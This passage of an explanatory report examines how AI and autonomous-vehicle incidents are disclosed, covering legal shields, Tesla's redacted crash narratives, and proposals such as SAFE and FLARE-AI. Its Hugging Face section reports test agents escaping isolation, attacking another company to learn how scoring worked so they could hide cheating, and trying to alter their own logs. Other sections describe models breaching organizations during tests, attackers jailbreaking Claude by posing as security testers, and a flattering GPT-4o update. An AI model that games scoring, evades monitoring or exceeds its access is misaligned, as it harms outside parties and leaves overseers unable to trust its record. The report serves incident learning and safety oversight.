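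Article 78 requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. It does not stop a regulator from acting on a report, and it does not cover the company's own copy. A European directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly includes software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. European companies may therefore come to share some of American companies' worry about discovery.

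Although the EU's AI Office already has a duty of confidentiality, it judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face hack insufficient. This is only one case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to be brief, but confidentiality was evidently not enough to get the office the detail it wanted.

H.R. 9333 was introduced in Congress in June 2026. McGregor says it would define terms ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and misuse, and create a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary measures. Agreed definitions would make incident counts easier to compare, but would not by themselves make it safer to write a candid account.

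### Talks between rival developers

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, so lawyers worry when rivals exchange information. The 2015 Act exempts exchanging threat indicators and helping to investigate or stop a threat. It does not exempt price-fixing, dividing up markets or trading plans for future products. DHS and DOJ note that antitrust officials had already said in 2014 that sharing threat information would normally be lawful, so the exemption mostly added certainty.

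The exemption probably wouldn't cover two developers who discussed the visa applications, because nobody attacked anything. They probably wouldn't need it, because describing how a test environment failed doesn't restrain competition. Discussing what to do next is riskier. If they agreed to delay their new agents until both had fixed the problem, customers could argue that the companies had agreed not to compete.

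In September 2026, chatbot subscribers made a related claim, alleging that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

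The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not incident reports, but a cautious lawyer might now remove release dates, customer names and plans for new features from anything shared with a rival. Readers would lose little from most of these cuts. An incident in an unreleased model is harder to handle, because describing what the model did also reveals to competitors what the next product can do.

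### Whether protection shields negligence

A safe harbor could help a company that deserves to lose in court. If a vendor did nothing for months after learning that its agent confused customers, the vendor's own analysis may be the best proof. Making that analysis privileged would leave victims with less compensation and the vendor with less reason to be careful. The victims who lose this evidence may also not be the people who benefit from the shared lesson.

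Defenders of such laws reply that a law can protect a report without protecting the facts in it. Under the patient-safety law, the chart remains available however much a hospital writes in its analysis. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 makes a similar distinction. Once its overdue rules take effect, companies in critical industries will have to report serious cyber incidents. The Act keeps these reports, and documents created solely to prepare them, out of evidence, but everything else a company wrote about the incident stays open to discovery. Pilots' protection from penalties is similar because the FAA can still act on what it learns from radar.

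The reply is weaker for AI incidents because outsiders have a harder time getting the facts. A patient usually knows which hospital provided the treatment, and the hospital has to keep a chart. Hillview's staff might notice 16 missing appointments without ever learning that another clinic's agent had cancelled them. The logs that could prove it belong to the vendor, which may delete them after 30 days. A privilege for incident analyses would therefore be much easier to defend if companies also had to preserve the logs and tell the people affected.

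### More reports or fuller ones

CNAS argues that the 2015 Act has demonstrably strengthened American cyber defenses by giving companies the confidence to share. The Act's effect on the volume of sharing is hard to isolate, because yearly AIS totals swung widely from 2017 to 2024 as a few big contributors came and went, while the protections stayed the same. The lapses in the Act's protections suggest that they do make some companies more willing to share with the government. There is much less evidence that they lead companies to include more detail, since AIS indicators lacked context even though the law allowed it.

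The 2015 Act was not a good test of whether legal protection makes companies more candid, though, since it left their own analyses open to discovery. The patient-safety law removed much more of the risk, and many hospitals say they learn from the accounts they exchange under it. But under that law experts also read the accounts and reply, much as NASA's analysts phone pilots, so the hospitals' answers cannot show how much the privilege and the experts each contribute. Privilege probably makes difficult questions safer to answer, but it doesn't ensure that anyone asks them. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its duty with a short and plain statement, however well the law protects what it sends.

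## AI incident reports with and without the detail

American carmakers must report much more about a crash than SB 53 requires AI developers to report about an incident. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports on a single federal form, which includes a written account of what happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep that account from the public. Most don't, but Tesla usually does, so outsiders can compare similar reports with and without the account.

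### Crash reports on one form

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving under set conditions. A driver-assistance system controls steering and speed, but a person must pay attention throughout. Companies must report a crash if either system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example if it killed someone or set off an airbag. NHTSA expects reports on about 3,700 driver-assistance crashes and 5,400 automated-driving crashes a year (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

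NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal information, including the day of the crash. Companies can also claim three fields as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA staff still see the unredacted reports.

Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and withholds the narrative from 99.9% of them, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Waymo, Zoox and other robotaxi operators published detailed narratives, while Tesla withheld all of its robotaxi narratives until May 2026, when it released those for its 17 crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarizes them.

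| Details visible without the narrative | What the narrative added |
|---|---|
| July 2025, metal fence, 8 mph, minor injury | A remote operator took over and drove up a curb into the fence |
| December 2025, curb, 17 mph | Uneven pavement had punctured a tire, and the car hit the curb while pulling over |
| March 2026, pickup truck, 0 mph | The truck drove into the back of the Tesla at a stop sign |

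In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, and in one a dog ran into it. In the other eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. The narratives show that remote operators were driving in two of those eight and that a punctured tire explains another. Without the narratives, a reader would probably have blamed the software for all eight.

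The public fields include the Tesla's speed, which was zero in six of the eight crashes with other road users. Even without the redacted narratives, a careful reader could have guessed that somebody had hit a stationary Tesla in those six. Electrek therefore overstates the loss when it argues that the redactions made it impossible to distinguish other drivers' mistakes from failures of Tesla's system. The narratives were most useful when the fields suggested the wrong cause.

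Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* singled out the two crashes with remote operators. In both, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help, and the operator then drove into an obstacle. Any company that uses remote drivers could learn from this, but would have had to wait ten months to read about the first crash. Tesla knew about that crash and still had a similar one in January 2026, so having the information did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. Tesla wrote the narratives itself, and NHTSA doesn't require independent verification.

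The narratives aren't enough to determine whether the cars are safe. In February, before Tesla released the narratives, Fortune (2026) described Tesla's robotaxis as four to eight times worse than human drivers. The narratives show that other people caused about half the crashes, but this doesn't refute Fortune's comparison, because human drivers also get hit from behind. A fair comparison requires the number of miles driven, which isn't included on the federal form. Fortune's figure for Waymo, 80% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 127 million miles, depends on mileage from other sources. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the form because it uses the reports to detect defects early, not to compare companies.

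### Tesla's reasons and the fatal crashes

Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about NHTSA's questions on eight crashes, argues that the company's answers would reveal what its software can do, which data its cars record and transmit, and how its staff investigate incidents. Competitors might well learn something from such material, but much less from a sentence about a truck hitting a Tesla at a stop sign.

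Tesla has not released the narratives of crashes involving its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 such crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) still questioned what the public could learn from the redacted records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

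People can still work out which crash a redacted report describes. By mid-October, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes to local news stories that did not mention driver assistance. In one report, NHTSA had removed the day of the crash but left the month, the time, the town (Moraine, Ohio), the car's model and the fact that it hit a motorcycle. Electrek converted the time from 00:09 Coordinated Universal Time to 8:09 p.m. local time. Police had recorded only one fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month, at about 8:15 p.m.

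The matched reports added facts the news stories lacked. After a Tesla left the road in Clute, Texas, in a crash that killed the driver, police suspected a medical episode. Tesla's report showed that driver assistance was engaged and the car had been traveling at 104 mph. But Electrek could not determine whether the system was Autopilot or FSD, because Tesla had hidden the software version.

Some patterns are visible even without narratives. In Florida, and again in Arizona a few weeks later, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live highway lane with driver assistance engaged, killing the Tesla's driver. But Popa (2026) points out in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, so an outsider can't tell whether the software stopped them, the drivers did or something broke, or whether a later update solved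 the problem. The form also covers systems that were switched off up to 30 seconds before a crash, so a report alone does not show that the system caused the crash.

These redactions hide the cause of a crash but leave the crash easy to identify. NASA does nearly the opposite with pilots' reports. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, told NHTSA that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, although some technical specifications may deserve protection.

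NHTSA responded to such complaints in May 2026 by saying that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information and that it would continue to review companies' confidentiality claims. It left the reporting rules unchanged. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argued in a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject these claims but does not use it against Tesla.

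### An espionage report without indicators

AI security reports often lack the opposite details to the crash reports, giving a full narrative but no traces to search for. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, about a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions.

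Anthropic's report explained that the attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. It also noted that Claude sometimes hindered them by inventing results, such as login credentials that did not work. But it listed no internet addresses, domain names or file fingerprints. Security researchers complained that without these they could neither search their own networks for the group nor check Anthropic's claims.

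Microsoft's *SesameOp*, published the same month, was more useful for detection. It described malware that received commands through OpenAI's API, and it named the malicious files and explained how they worked. A company could search its computers for those files. It could also look for programs that contacted OpenAI without a reason to, and this check would still be useful after the attackers renamed the files.

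Reasonable arguments support withholding indicators from the espionage report. Anthropic had already notified the affected organizations and was working with the authorities. The attackers relied mostly on common security tools, so fingerprints of those tools would also have matched legitimate security tests. Some traces might have identified victims. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, so many of the attackers' addresses would have been out of date by the time the report came out in November.

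Those arguments are better reasons for choosing indicators carefully than for publishing none. Even old addresses would have helped companies that still had their logs from September. AI developers could use the report without any indicators, because they can train a model to rely less on a user's claim to be a security tester.

### Who learned what about the Hugging Face intrusion

Several organizations published accounts of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, so readers can see what each added. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of their hacking skills. The company had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test.

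Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose agent it was or, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, whether the agent's model was a commercial service or one that anyone could download. The disclosure lacked these details because Hugging Face didn't have them, not because it had redacted them.

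| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had entered its systems | Its own monitoring |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible | An internal alert and investigation |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI |
| July 24 | Anthropic | Its models had entered three other organizations' systems | A review of its own tests |
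| July 27 | Anthropic's testing partner and affected organizations | The same | Anthropic |
| July 28 | The public | Which software flaw had given OpenAI's agents internet access | OpenAI |
| August 26 | The public | Why the agents had attacked | Outside investigators |

OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." The dates in OpenAI's August report corrected the impression, which a reader could easily have formed, that OpenAI noticed the attack before Hugging Face announced it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI's monitoring raised the relevant alert only on July 19. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

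*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds, from a talk by OpenAI staff, that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of tests. Other developers can learn more about monitoring from these delays in detection than from OpenAI's original statement.

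### A short warning that worked

OpenAI's first statement helped Anthropic find incidents of its own, even though it did not name the flawed software or include any logs. It explained that models in a supposedly isolated test had reached the internet and attacked another company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs.

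Anthropic says it began the review on July 23, stopped all such tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so they learned of the incidents only because of Anthropic's review.

A more specific warning might have been less useful. OpenAI's agents had exploited a software flaw, while Anthropic's had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which helped run the tests. Anthropic looked for any evidence that models had reached the internet from environments that should have blocked access, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). If it had searched only for traces of the flaw, it would probably have missed all three incidents.

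That search can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so evidence of access alone would not have revealed a problem.

OpenAI's short warning worked partly because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its own tests. OpenAI's name probably also helped. A competitor might not have stopped its tests and read 141,000 transcripts because of an anonymous note that some developer's agent had escaped.

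### What the fuller accounts changed

More detail later changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI believed its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI then gave METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The groups concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so they could hide that they had cheated.

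The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can store the answers where the agents can't reach them. If they are trying to hide cheating, the developer also needs to protect its scoring and monitoring from them. The agents had even tried to alter the logs of their own actions, so an investigator could receive misleading logs even if no reviewer had redacted anything.

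The agents' reasoning was on OpenAI's computers, so Hugging Face could not have supplied this explanation. Its 23-page post-mortem did include evidence from its own systems and an account of about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the post-mortem with the brief update that OpenAI published at about the same time.

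The shorter document contained one important fact that the longer one lacked. OpenAI named Artifactory, a widely used product for managing software packages, as the source of the flaw, while Hugging Face had described only the type of product. Artifactory's users then knew that they needed to install the fix, so the name was more useful to them than most of the longer document's 23 pages.

Naming companies can also mislead readers. Early reports suggested that the agents had broken into Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's infrastructure was intact and the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to a Modal customer. The early reports could have made Modal's other customers worry about a break-in that had not happened.

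Even the August reports left gaps. The 91-page METR and Redwood report covered only July 7 to 13, although OpenAI staff had traced the activity back to May. OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Without it, an outsider can't tell how much the instructions contributed to the incident or repeat the test on another model. Axios reports that SAFE, the exchange that companies proposed after these incidents, would require members to preserve prompts.

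### Detailed post-mortems

Companies have published unusually candid accounts of some failures that involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model agreed with users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, in May.

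The account covered training, testing and the decision to release the update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Standard tests and trials with users gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

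Another developer could use this to add such a test and take testers' doubts more seriously, but could not reproduce the failure exactly, because OpenAI did not publish the model or its training data. A lawyer might have cut the testers' warning, since it shows that the company had some reason to wait.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, published in September 2025, is more useful for fixing problems. After users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse, Anthropic found three overlapping bugs. The report gives dates, affected models and technical causes for each. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another involved a fault in the compiler for Google's AI chips. Other companies also used this compiler, so their engineers could check for the same problem.

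Anthropic's privacy rules had slowed the investigation. They limited engineers' access to users' conversations unless the users had submitted them as feedback, which made it harder to find examples of the bad answers and reproduce the bugs. Protecting privacy therefore reduced what the company itself could learn, even before it had written a report.

These post-mortems show that a company can publish a lot of detail under its own name, but the incidents they describe were not typical. Users had already noticed both problems, so silence would not have hidden them. The companies also had a reason to publish, because they had customers to reassure, and they did not have to describe a criminal investigation or a break-in at another business.

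### When nobody had the detail

The AI Incident Database often lacks the cause of an incident because journalists usually learn what an AI system did before anyone explains why. McGregor and Nikiforos Pittaras developed a way to classify the database's entries by cause. They found that a system's purpose was nearly always known and its technology was often known, but experts usually had to infer the technical failure. Their classification therefore separates known causes from possible ones.

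Local reporters covering the fatal Tesla crash in Moraine described the vehicle only as a sedan. The original coverage of the other eight crashes that Electrek matched didn't mention driver assistance. Readers of these stories would not have known to add the crashes to a database of AI incidents. Tesla had the missing information, so it could still release it.

Sometimes even the manufacturer doesn't know a crash has happened. Consumer Reports cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned about the first from a social media post two weeks later, and about the second when investigators contacted the company a month later. Its cars sent back data for evaluating the system, but Ford had not designed that data collection to report crashes.

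Comparing manufacturers by their crash counts is risky. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. This may partly explain Tesla's large share of reports, as may the number of miles its customers drive with the systems on. Ford publishes its narratives, but they cover only the crashes it hears about.

A regulator could recover a redacted narrative by rejecting the company's confidentiality claim, but not a log that a car never recorded or the company has deleted. To prevent that loss, governments would need rules, in place before an incident, on what to record and how long to keep it.

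### What readers could do with each report

The table rates the reports against the four uses of an AI incident report. The ratings are judgments based on individual cases, not results of controlled tests. The cases differ in severity, publicity and company, as well as in how much detail was published. Tesla's 17 robotaxi reports come closest to a fair comparison, because the same crashes appear with and without their narratives. The "counting" rating covers whether a report gives enough consistent information to add the event to a total, not whether anyone can calculate a rate.

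| Report | Detection | Repair | Prevention | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla crash reports without narratives | partly | no | little | yes |
| Tesla robotaxi reports with narratives | yes | little | yes | yes, by cause |
| Anthropic on the espionage campaign | little | partly | yes | partly |
| Microsoft on SesameOp | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face | yes, for developers with their own logs | no | partly | yes |
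| All the later Hugging Face accounts together | yes | partly, without the prompt | yes | yes |
| OpenAI on flattery | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Anthropic on degraded answers | yes | yes, for the shared compiler | yes | yes |
| A database entry based only on news stories | little | no | sometimes | partly |

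## Ways to give different readers different amounts of detail

A company can give different readers different versions of a sanitized report. An engineer repairing a similar system needs software versions and logs, but a regulator counting incidents doesn't, so a single report will either expose more than the regulator needs or omit details the engineer needs. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to two research groups and published a 37-page report for everyone else.

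### Labels on what recipients may pass on

The easiest solution is to write the limits on sharing on the document itself. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, which currently has five labels for this.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
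| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

In the invented booking incident, the vendor could share the full log with one investigator under TLP:RED. It could send the version number and the "shared memory" setting to other software vendors under TLP:AMBER, which would let them warn their own clinics. Under the stricter label, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, they could not pass the warning on. The vendor could publish a one-line description of the failure under TLP:CLEAR.

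Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels let senders share a report without deleting any detail, but they rely on recipients to follow them. A recipient who ignores a label risks little more than losing the sender's trust, and a label does not override a court order. Labels therefore work best in small groups whose members know one another. Senders can also choose a label that is too strict. An analyst who receives a warning marked TLP:RED is not allowed to pass it to the colleague who runs the firewall. The protocol is only a convention, so it has no reports or fixes of its own to count.

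### An intermediary that sees everything

A trusted intermediary receives full reports, asks questions and gives each group of readers a suitable version, as NASA does with pilots' reports. An intermediary for AI developers could also protect a source by waiting until others report the same problem. If only one of eight developers has reported that its agents hid evidence of cheating, a public warning might identify that developer. Once three have reported it, the intermediary can describe a failure at "several developers" and include every detail the three reports share. Waiting would work for lessons about how agents fail, which stay useful, but not for information such as an attacker's address, which soon goes out of date.

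An intermediary also puts everyone's secrets in one place, where they risk being exposed, as when a hacker intercepted CERT's documents in 2003. It can also analyze only what companies give it. METR and Redwood Research filled this role for the Hugging Face attack, but their report covered only one week of the activity, which OpenAI's staff had traced back to May.

Nobody yet does this for the whole AI industry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) reports that companies investigate AI incidents internally and have no widely adopted framework for sharing the results confidentially.

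### Exchanges for members

Companies may report more incidents if reporting helps them get access to data on others. In autumn 2024 MITRE, the nonprofit that helped develop the STIX format, opened an exchange for AI incidents with more than 15 partners, including JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Microsoft. Anyone can submit an incident on its website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for a trusted group that receives anonymized data on other incidents (MITRE, 2024).

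*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange's questions, which cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The exchange builds on STIX, so security software can read the entries. STIX has fields for context, but contributors to other STIX feeds left most of them empty. The question about the attacker also has no answer when an agent fails by itself.

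Everyone else can read ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, which includes case studies under real names. One concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many machines. People disagreed about whether a missing authorization check was a flaw or a feature, so security scans did not look for it. Attackers exploited the missing check for seven months to steal data and computing power, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. Readers need to know the program was Ray because only those who run it have to check for the problem.

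Reciprocal access rewards a company for submitting a report, whether or not the report is useful. MITRE's announcement doesn't mention a minimum level of detail or a duty to keep contributing. Companies that have not yet had an incident may also struggle to get access, although they could benefit most from a warning.

It is hard to tell whether the offer attracts good reports. In May 2025, *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out MITRE's plan to speed up the exchange, but neither that plan nor the launch announcements give the number of incidents received, organizations admitted or problems fixed.

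The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is for companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies run similar systems, so they can probably use technical details that would mean little to a hospital or bank. They could also often guess which member a report came from, so agreed rules on what members may do with the information would protect that member more than removing names would.

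Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information continuously and in several directions, unlike a company filing a formal report to an authority. In its May 2026 presentation, the Forum advised against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The presentation lists the kinds of information that members exchange but gives no figures on how much they have shared or what they fixed as a result.

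### The SAFE proposal

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would combine an intermediary with a schedule for releasing information in stages. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, published a draft of the proposal on August 4, 2026, a week after the group formed. Nvidia and Hugging Face were among the five members that led the drafting.

Members would report three kinds of event, according to Axios:

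- An AI system accesses or exploits another organization's system without authorization.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

They would also report certain near misses. Incidents would count regardless of intent, even if the target was believed to be simulated. Anthropic's three intrusions would count, even though they happened during tests that were supposed to be isolated. The 20 visa applications might not, since the State Department's site accepted them as it would from anyone. A coding agent that deletes a failing test inside its own company would probably fall outside the three categories too.

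In *SAFE Explained*, Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga calls for a wider scope, arguing that most AI activity takes place inside a company's own systems and that an incident can be something an agent failed to do.

The draft calls for much more evidence than the OECD's form does. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, outside software, credentials, approvals and a complete timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether a partner had undermined a control the company relied on. This question applies well to Anthropic's case, given its misunderstanding with Irregular.

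A duty to preserve evidence is useful even if SAFE's analysts never see all of it, because companies often delete logs before anyone knows they matter. But many companies may never have collected the evidence. Mitiga's Ariel Parnes suggests that security teams imagine an agent went rogue yesterday and work out how much of SAFE's list they could produce.

The table shows the proposed deadlines, including the 72-hour one that Cybersecurity Dive reports. The last column applies them to the Hugging Face attack, assuming that each deadline is counted from July 20, when OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

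| Deadline | What the company must do | Date for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations | July 20 |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | July 23 |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | July 24 |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | August 19 |
| 90 days | Provide an update on the repair | October 18 |

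OpenAI disclosed sooner than SAFE's schedule would have required, without any such rule in place. It told the public on July 21, and Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own incidents on July 23, a day before a confidential report to SAFE would have been due. If OpenAI had waited the full 30 days to publish, Anthropic might have kept running the same kind of test for weeks. SAFE's schedule would have been too slow for the most useful warning in the affair, unless its analysts had warned other developers themselves.

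Releasing a report in stages gets urgent facts out before the investigation ends, but the later stages may never be published. SAFE's 30-day report would be "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a company's lawyers could still remove the detection date or which safeguard failed. Readers may also remember the first version and miss the correction. This could easily have happened with early accounts that wrongly suggested a break-in at Modal Labs.

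Parnes argues that disclosure deadlines, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day rule, encourage companies to share the minimum. Parnes thinks SAFE can work only as a place for learning, run by engineers rather than lawyers. The draft's own four-day deadline makes this harder, although keeping the first report confidential would help.

SAFE's backers don't want any single company or part of the industry to control its findings. The draft proposes independent governance with representatives from across the field, and with government agencies as "non-controlling observers". On September 2, Nvidia moved the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which already hosts software projects shared by competing companies.

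Accascina, the pilot whose essay on CircleID compares SAFE with NASA's program, objects that participating companies would still be at the center of SAFE, with no public body in the role NASA plays. Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories, design the tests and distribute the lessons, but does not want governments to have a veto or see confidential reports. Accascina wants these bodies involved before the pilot phase, because by its end the categories and working relationships will be hard to change.

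The draft offers no safe harbor. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter article, quotes it as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A plaintiff's lawyers could therefore obtain the logs that a member preserves for SAFE.

The alliance grew from about two dozen founding members to more than 120 in its first week. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa among them, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were members by September, but OpenAI and Anthropic still were not, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves Open Security Alliance to Linux Foundation*. Joining does not commit a company to report anything to SAFE.

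These absences matter because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the incidents that led to the proposal. Hugging Face belongs to the alliance, but it could have given SAFE only a victim's account of the July attack.

SAFE has no results to judge. *What Is SAFE?*, an August blog post from the security company Secure.com, noted that nobody could file a report yet and that the draft had no launch date. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

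### One report for many recipients

People outside a company can find failures too, and they have no reason to protect its reputation. But it is hard for them to reach everyone who needs to know. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and a researcher who wants to warn a dozen developers may need a day or more to fill in all their forms.

FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration in July 2026, is meant to replace those forms with one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a website that asks a few questions to classify the problem and then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and up to 30 are optional. The software suggests relevant developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them. If the problem involves child sexual abuse material, the site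 refuses the material and directs the reporter to the authorities.

This arrangement preserves what the reporter knows, because no company edits the report on the way. But the reporter usually can't see the logs or system prompt, so the developer still has to find the cause. Choosing recipients also takes care, because a working malicious prompt helps a developer test its repair but could help attackers if it reached a public database first.

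Researchers also need to feel safe enough to report. Longpre and Appel note that some companies' terms of service ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, which can discourage people from looking for flaws. They want developers to promise to protect researchers who act in good faith.

Zhu and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with 49 experts from 32 organizations, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. At its release, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. The announcement doesn't include the number of reports filed or flaws fixed.

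### Publishing a test in place of the story

Sometimes readers don't need the report. The booking vendor could publish a test that sets up two imaginary clinics, asks the agent to cancel all the first clinic's appointments, and checks whether any of the second clinic's disappear. The test would reveal nothing about Northgate, Hillview or the vendor's configuration.

In the earlier example, 5% of companies had the flaw, leaving it in place cost $200,000, and a full check with repair cost $20,000. If the published test costs $1,000 to run and always detects the flaw, every company should run it, and only the 5% that fail should pay for the full check. The average cost is then $1,000 + 0.05 × $20,000, or $2,000. Without information, the expected loss is $10,000, so the test is worth $8,000 per reader, the same as the full report.

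If the test detects only 80% of the flawed systems, its value falls to $6,200, which is still more than the $4,000 for the report that named only the product class. If it detects 50%, its value falls to $3,500, and the vaguer report becomes the better choice.

Reliable tests are harder to write for AI agents because the same agent may behave correctly one day and fail the next. If a flawed agent cancels the wrong bookings in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the flaw 90% of the time. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

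A company can also publish the fix. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the SAFE draft suggests blocking all network connections by default, listing permitted targets, having someone else check the isolation, and automatically stopping an agent when its permitted scope is uncertain. Blocking connections by default would have prevented the visa applications, and a developer could adopt this rule without knowing about that incident. The draft also envisages publishing detection rules and configurations that software can apply directly.

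Some of the tools exist. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* mentions two from Microsoft, PyRIT and RAMPART, that help security teams turn lessons from an incident into a repeatable check. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. SecurityWeek gives no figures on incidents these tools have prevented.

A test detects only the failure its author had in mind. For instance, a test for the flaw in Artifactory would not have helped Anthropic find its own three incidents. A test can also contain the exploit, and developers may train their systems to pass it without fixing the underlying weakness.

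### Committing to the details now and releasing them later

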